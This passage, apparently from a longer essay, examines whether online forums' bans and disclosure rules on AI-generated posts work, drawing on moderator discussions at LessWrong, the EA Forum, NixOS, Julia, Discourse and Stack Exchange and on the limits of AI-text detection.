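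Forums are more likely to ban AI replies if they already have a lot of them, so a forum with an effective ban can still have more of them than forums without one. A ban can also look effective when it isn't, because moderators who write a rule may be quicker to delete bad comments of every kind, and their forum would then have had few AI replies even without the rule. Subject also affects the comparison, since a forum for factual questions attracts more pasted answers than one for political arguments.

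A ban can also change how many AI replies are counted without changing how many are posted. The count may rise because members who know about the rule report more of them, or fall because posters disguise them better.

Comparing one forum before and after its ban avoids only some of these problems, because other things change over the same period. New models come out, and members take easy questions to a chatbot instead of the forum. If a forum gets half as many questions, its AI replies could also fall by half, even if the ban had no effect.

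### What forums report about their own rules

LessWrong's moderators enforced the site's first rule unevenly against established members, which they blame partly on how they had set up their moderation system. In March 2026 they began automatically rejecting established members' posts that scored too high on an AI detector, as they already did for newcomers, and lowered the maximum score allowed. This should make enforcement more even, but the announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, gives no figures for posts wrongly rejected.

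The rule evidently hasn't stopped newcomers from submitting AI text. In the comments, a moderator mentions a "daily deluge" of new users who vouch for their posts but are largely producing slop. The filter keeps most of it from reaching readers.

The same discussion shows how a rule could drive away good writing. Neel Nanda said that if he had needed to label his popular dictated posts as AI-written, he would have broken the rule or published them on his own blog. The moderators reassured him, but a lesser-known member might not have asked.

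The EA Forum's disclosure rule lasted about two months. Moderators saw low-effort AI posts whose authors claimed to have edited them substantially, as well as unnecessary disclosures from members who had used AI only for research or not at all. One member thought the forum's default warning box was scaring people into mentioning every use of AI.

These errors make a notice much less useful. Suppose models wrote most of the text in 20 of 100 posts. Ten of those 20 posts carry a notice, and so do 20 of the other 80, which don't need one. A reader who skips every post with a notice will miss 20 that people wrote and still see ten that models wrote. Careful members who add a notice also lose readers. Automatic labels avoid these problems if the detector is accurate.

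On the NixOS forum, moderators required disclosure in announcements of AI-written software, partly to keep the first six replies from being a fight about AI. One member replied that the rule wasn't working, because if an author decided a project wasn't "substantially" AI-written and left out the notice, other members would search the code for signs of AI and post what they found. The member, who rarely lets a model write anything, expected the same treatment. Another person asked the moderators to remove a link to their post, which someone had cited as a violation. They later said they had turned off notifications because they couldn't find out how to delete their account.

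The NixOS moderators may have contributed to this by asking members to remind each other of the rules in public. One member proposed allowing only flags instead. Others said they didn't know how to flag a violation because none of the listed reasons mentioned AI. A moderator answered that the reason chosen barely affects how the team handles a flag, but members who don't know that may not flag at all. The rule had been pinned for most of a month, yet one member learned of it only from a link in another thread.

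Members of the Julia forum were still complaining about AI-generated posts in 2026, although the forum had a rule on them. In the thread *I don't want to read LLM output*, a member calls an announcement of a new software package "unbearable", says flagging has not worked, and wants software to delete AI text automatically. The first reply quotes the existing rule and recommends flagging.

The Julia moderators may still have recognised the announcement, since another member explained that they deliberately give package announcements more leeway than ordinary posts. Members also disagreed about whether there was a problem. One looked through the recent announcements and found none unbearable, and another preferred them to the previous year's because of their detailed feature lists. The moderators risked losing members whatever they did, since the person who complained threatened to stay away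 if nothing changed, and an opponent thought automatic deletion would destroy the community.

Moderators who discussed their experiences on Discourse's support forum had equally mixed results. One who set up an AI agent to check new members' topics reports less work and fewer arguments. Another describes a "cat and mouse game" with posters who use humanizers, and says the detectors the team tried gave too many false positives.

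The difference may arise partly because the agent checks only some new members' topics, while the struggling team has to watch for disguised AI text everywhere. But the first moderator would also report success if posters had learned to write in ways that evade the agent's checks.

### Is an unenforceable rule useless?

A third moderator in that discussion thinks that nobody can detect AI text reliably and that anyone who claims otherwise is "selling snake oil". On this view, moderators can catch lazy attempts but have to judge other posts on their merits. If that is true, a ban seems to add little to an ordinary rule against bad posts.

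Moderators can stop the people who post the most AI replies without recognising most of those replies. If they recognise only one in ten, and each reply is equally hard to recognise, a member who pastes one has a 90% chance of going undetected, while a member who pastes 40 has about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰). A ban can therefore work against members who post in bulk to gain karma, even if it is almost unenforceable against occasional users. But members who write many replies themselves are also more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once, so moderators need better evidence than style before they suspend a prolific member.

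A rule can also influence people moderators would never catch. A NixOS moderator calls rules "anchoring points", since members have different ideas of what is respectful. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer to be helpful may not know that others mind. Telling them about the rule could be enough to stop them, and a moderator can link to it instead of defending a personal preference.

There is a little experimental support for the bans. In an experiment in *Unraveling the Impact*, 440 people responded to an imagined scenario, and they made more effort to show what they knew when the site restricted AI content. People may behave better in an imagined scenario than when they want votes on a real site, and showing knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer.

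From the end of May until August 2023, the company's instruction applied across the Stack Exchange network, and moderators could hardly enforce the ban, though it stayed in place. One commenter called it "a ban in name only". This period offers a rough test of how much enforcement mattered. Use of the words on Liu's list had already reached about 14% above trend in the second quarter and was still at that level in March 2024. If only enforcement had been holding AI answers back, use of these words might have jumped that summer and stayed higher, since few people went back to delete old answers.

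This is weak evidence that the norm survived, because Liu did not set out to test that and the data exclude Stack Overflow, where the dispute began. Many of the other sites may also have had little enforcement to begin with.

A rule can affect only people who know about it. In the discussion of the August 2023 settlement, a Stack Overflow user argued that the policy post and the help page clearly weren't enough, because people were still posting so many AI answers. As part of the settlement, the company agreed to show a warning when somebody pastes text into the answer box. Suppose 100 people a month are about to paste an AI answer, and 60 of them would stop if they knew the rule. If one in ten of those 60 has read the help page, the rule stops six people. A warning that everyone reads would stop all 60, and nobody would need to detect AI text to stop them.

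The other 40 would keep posting AI text, and they are probably the ones who care least about the forum. A rule that relies on conscience mostly affects conscientious people, including some whose AI-assisted posts were worth reading. The forum would then have less AI text, but it could be worse on average. Moderators might conclude that the rule had failed if they judge it by the posts they still have to remove.
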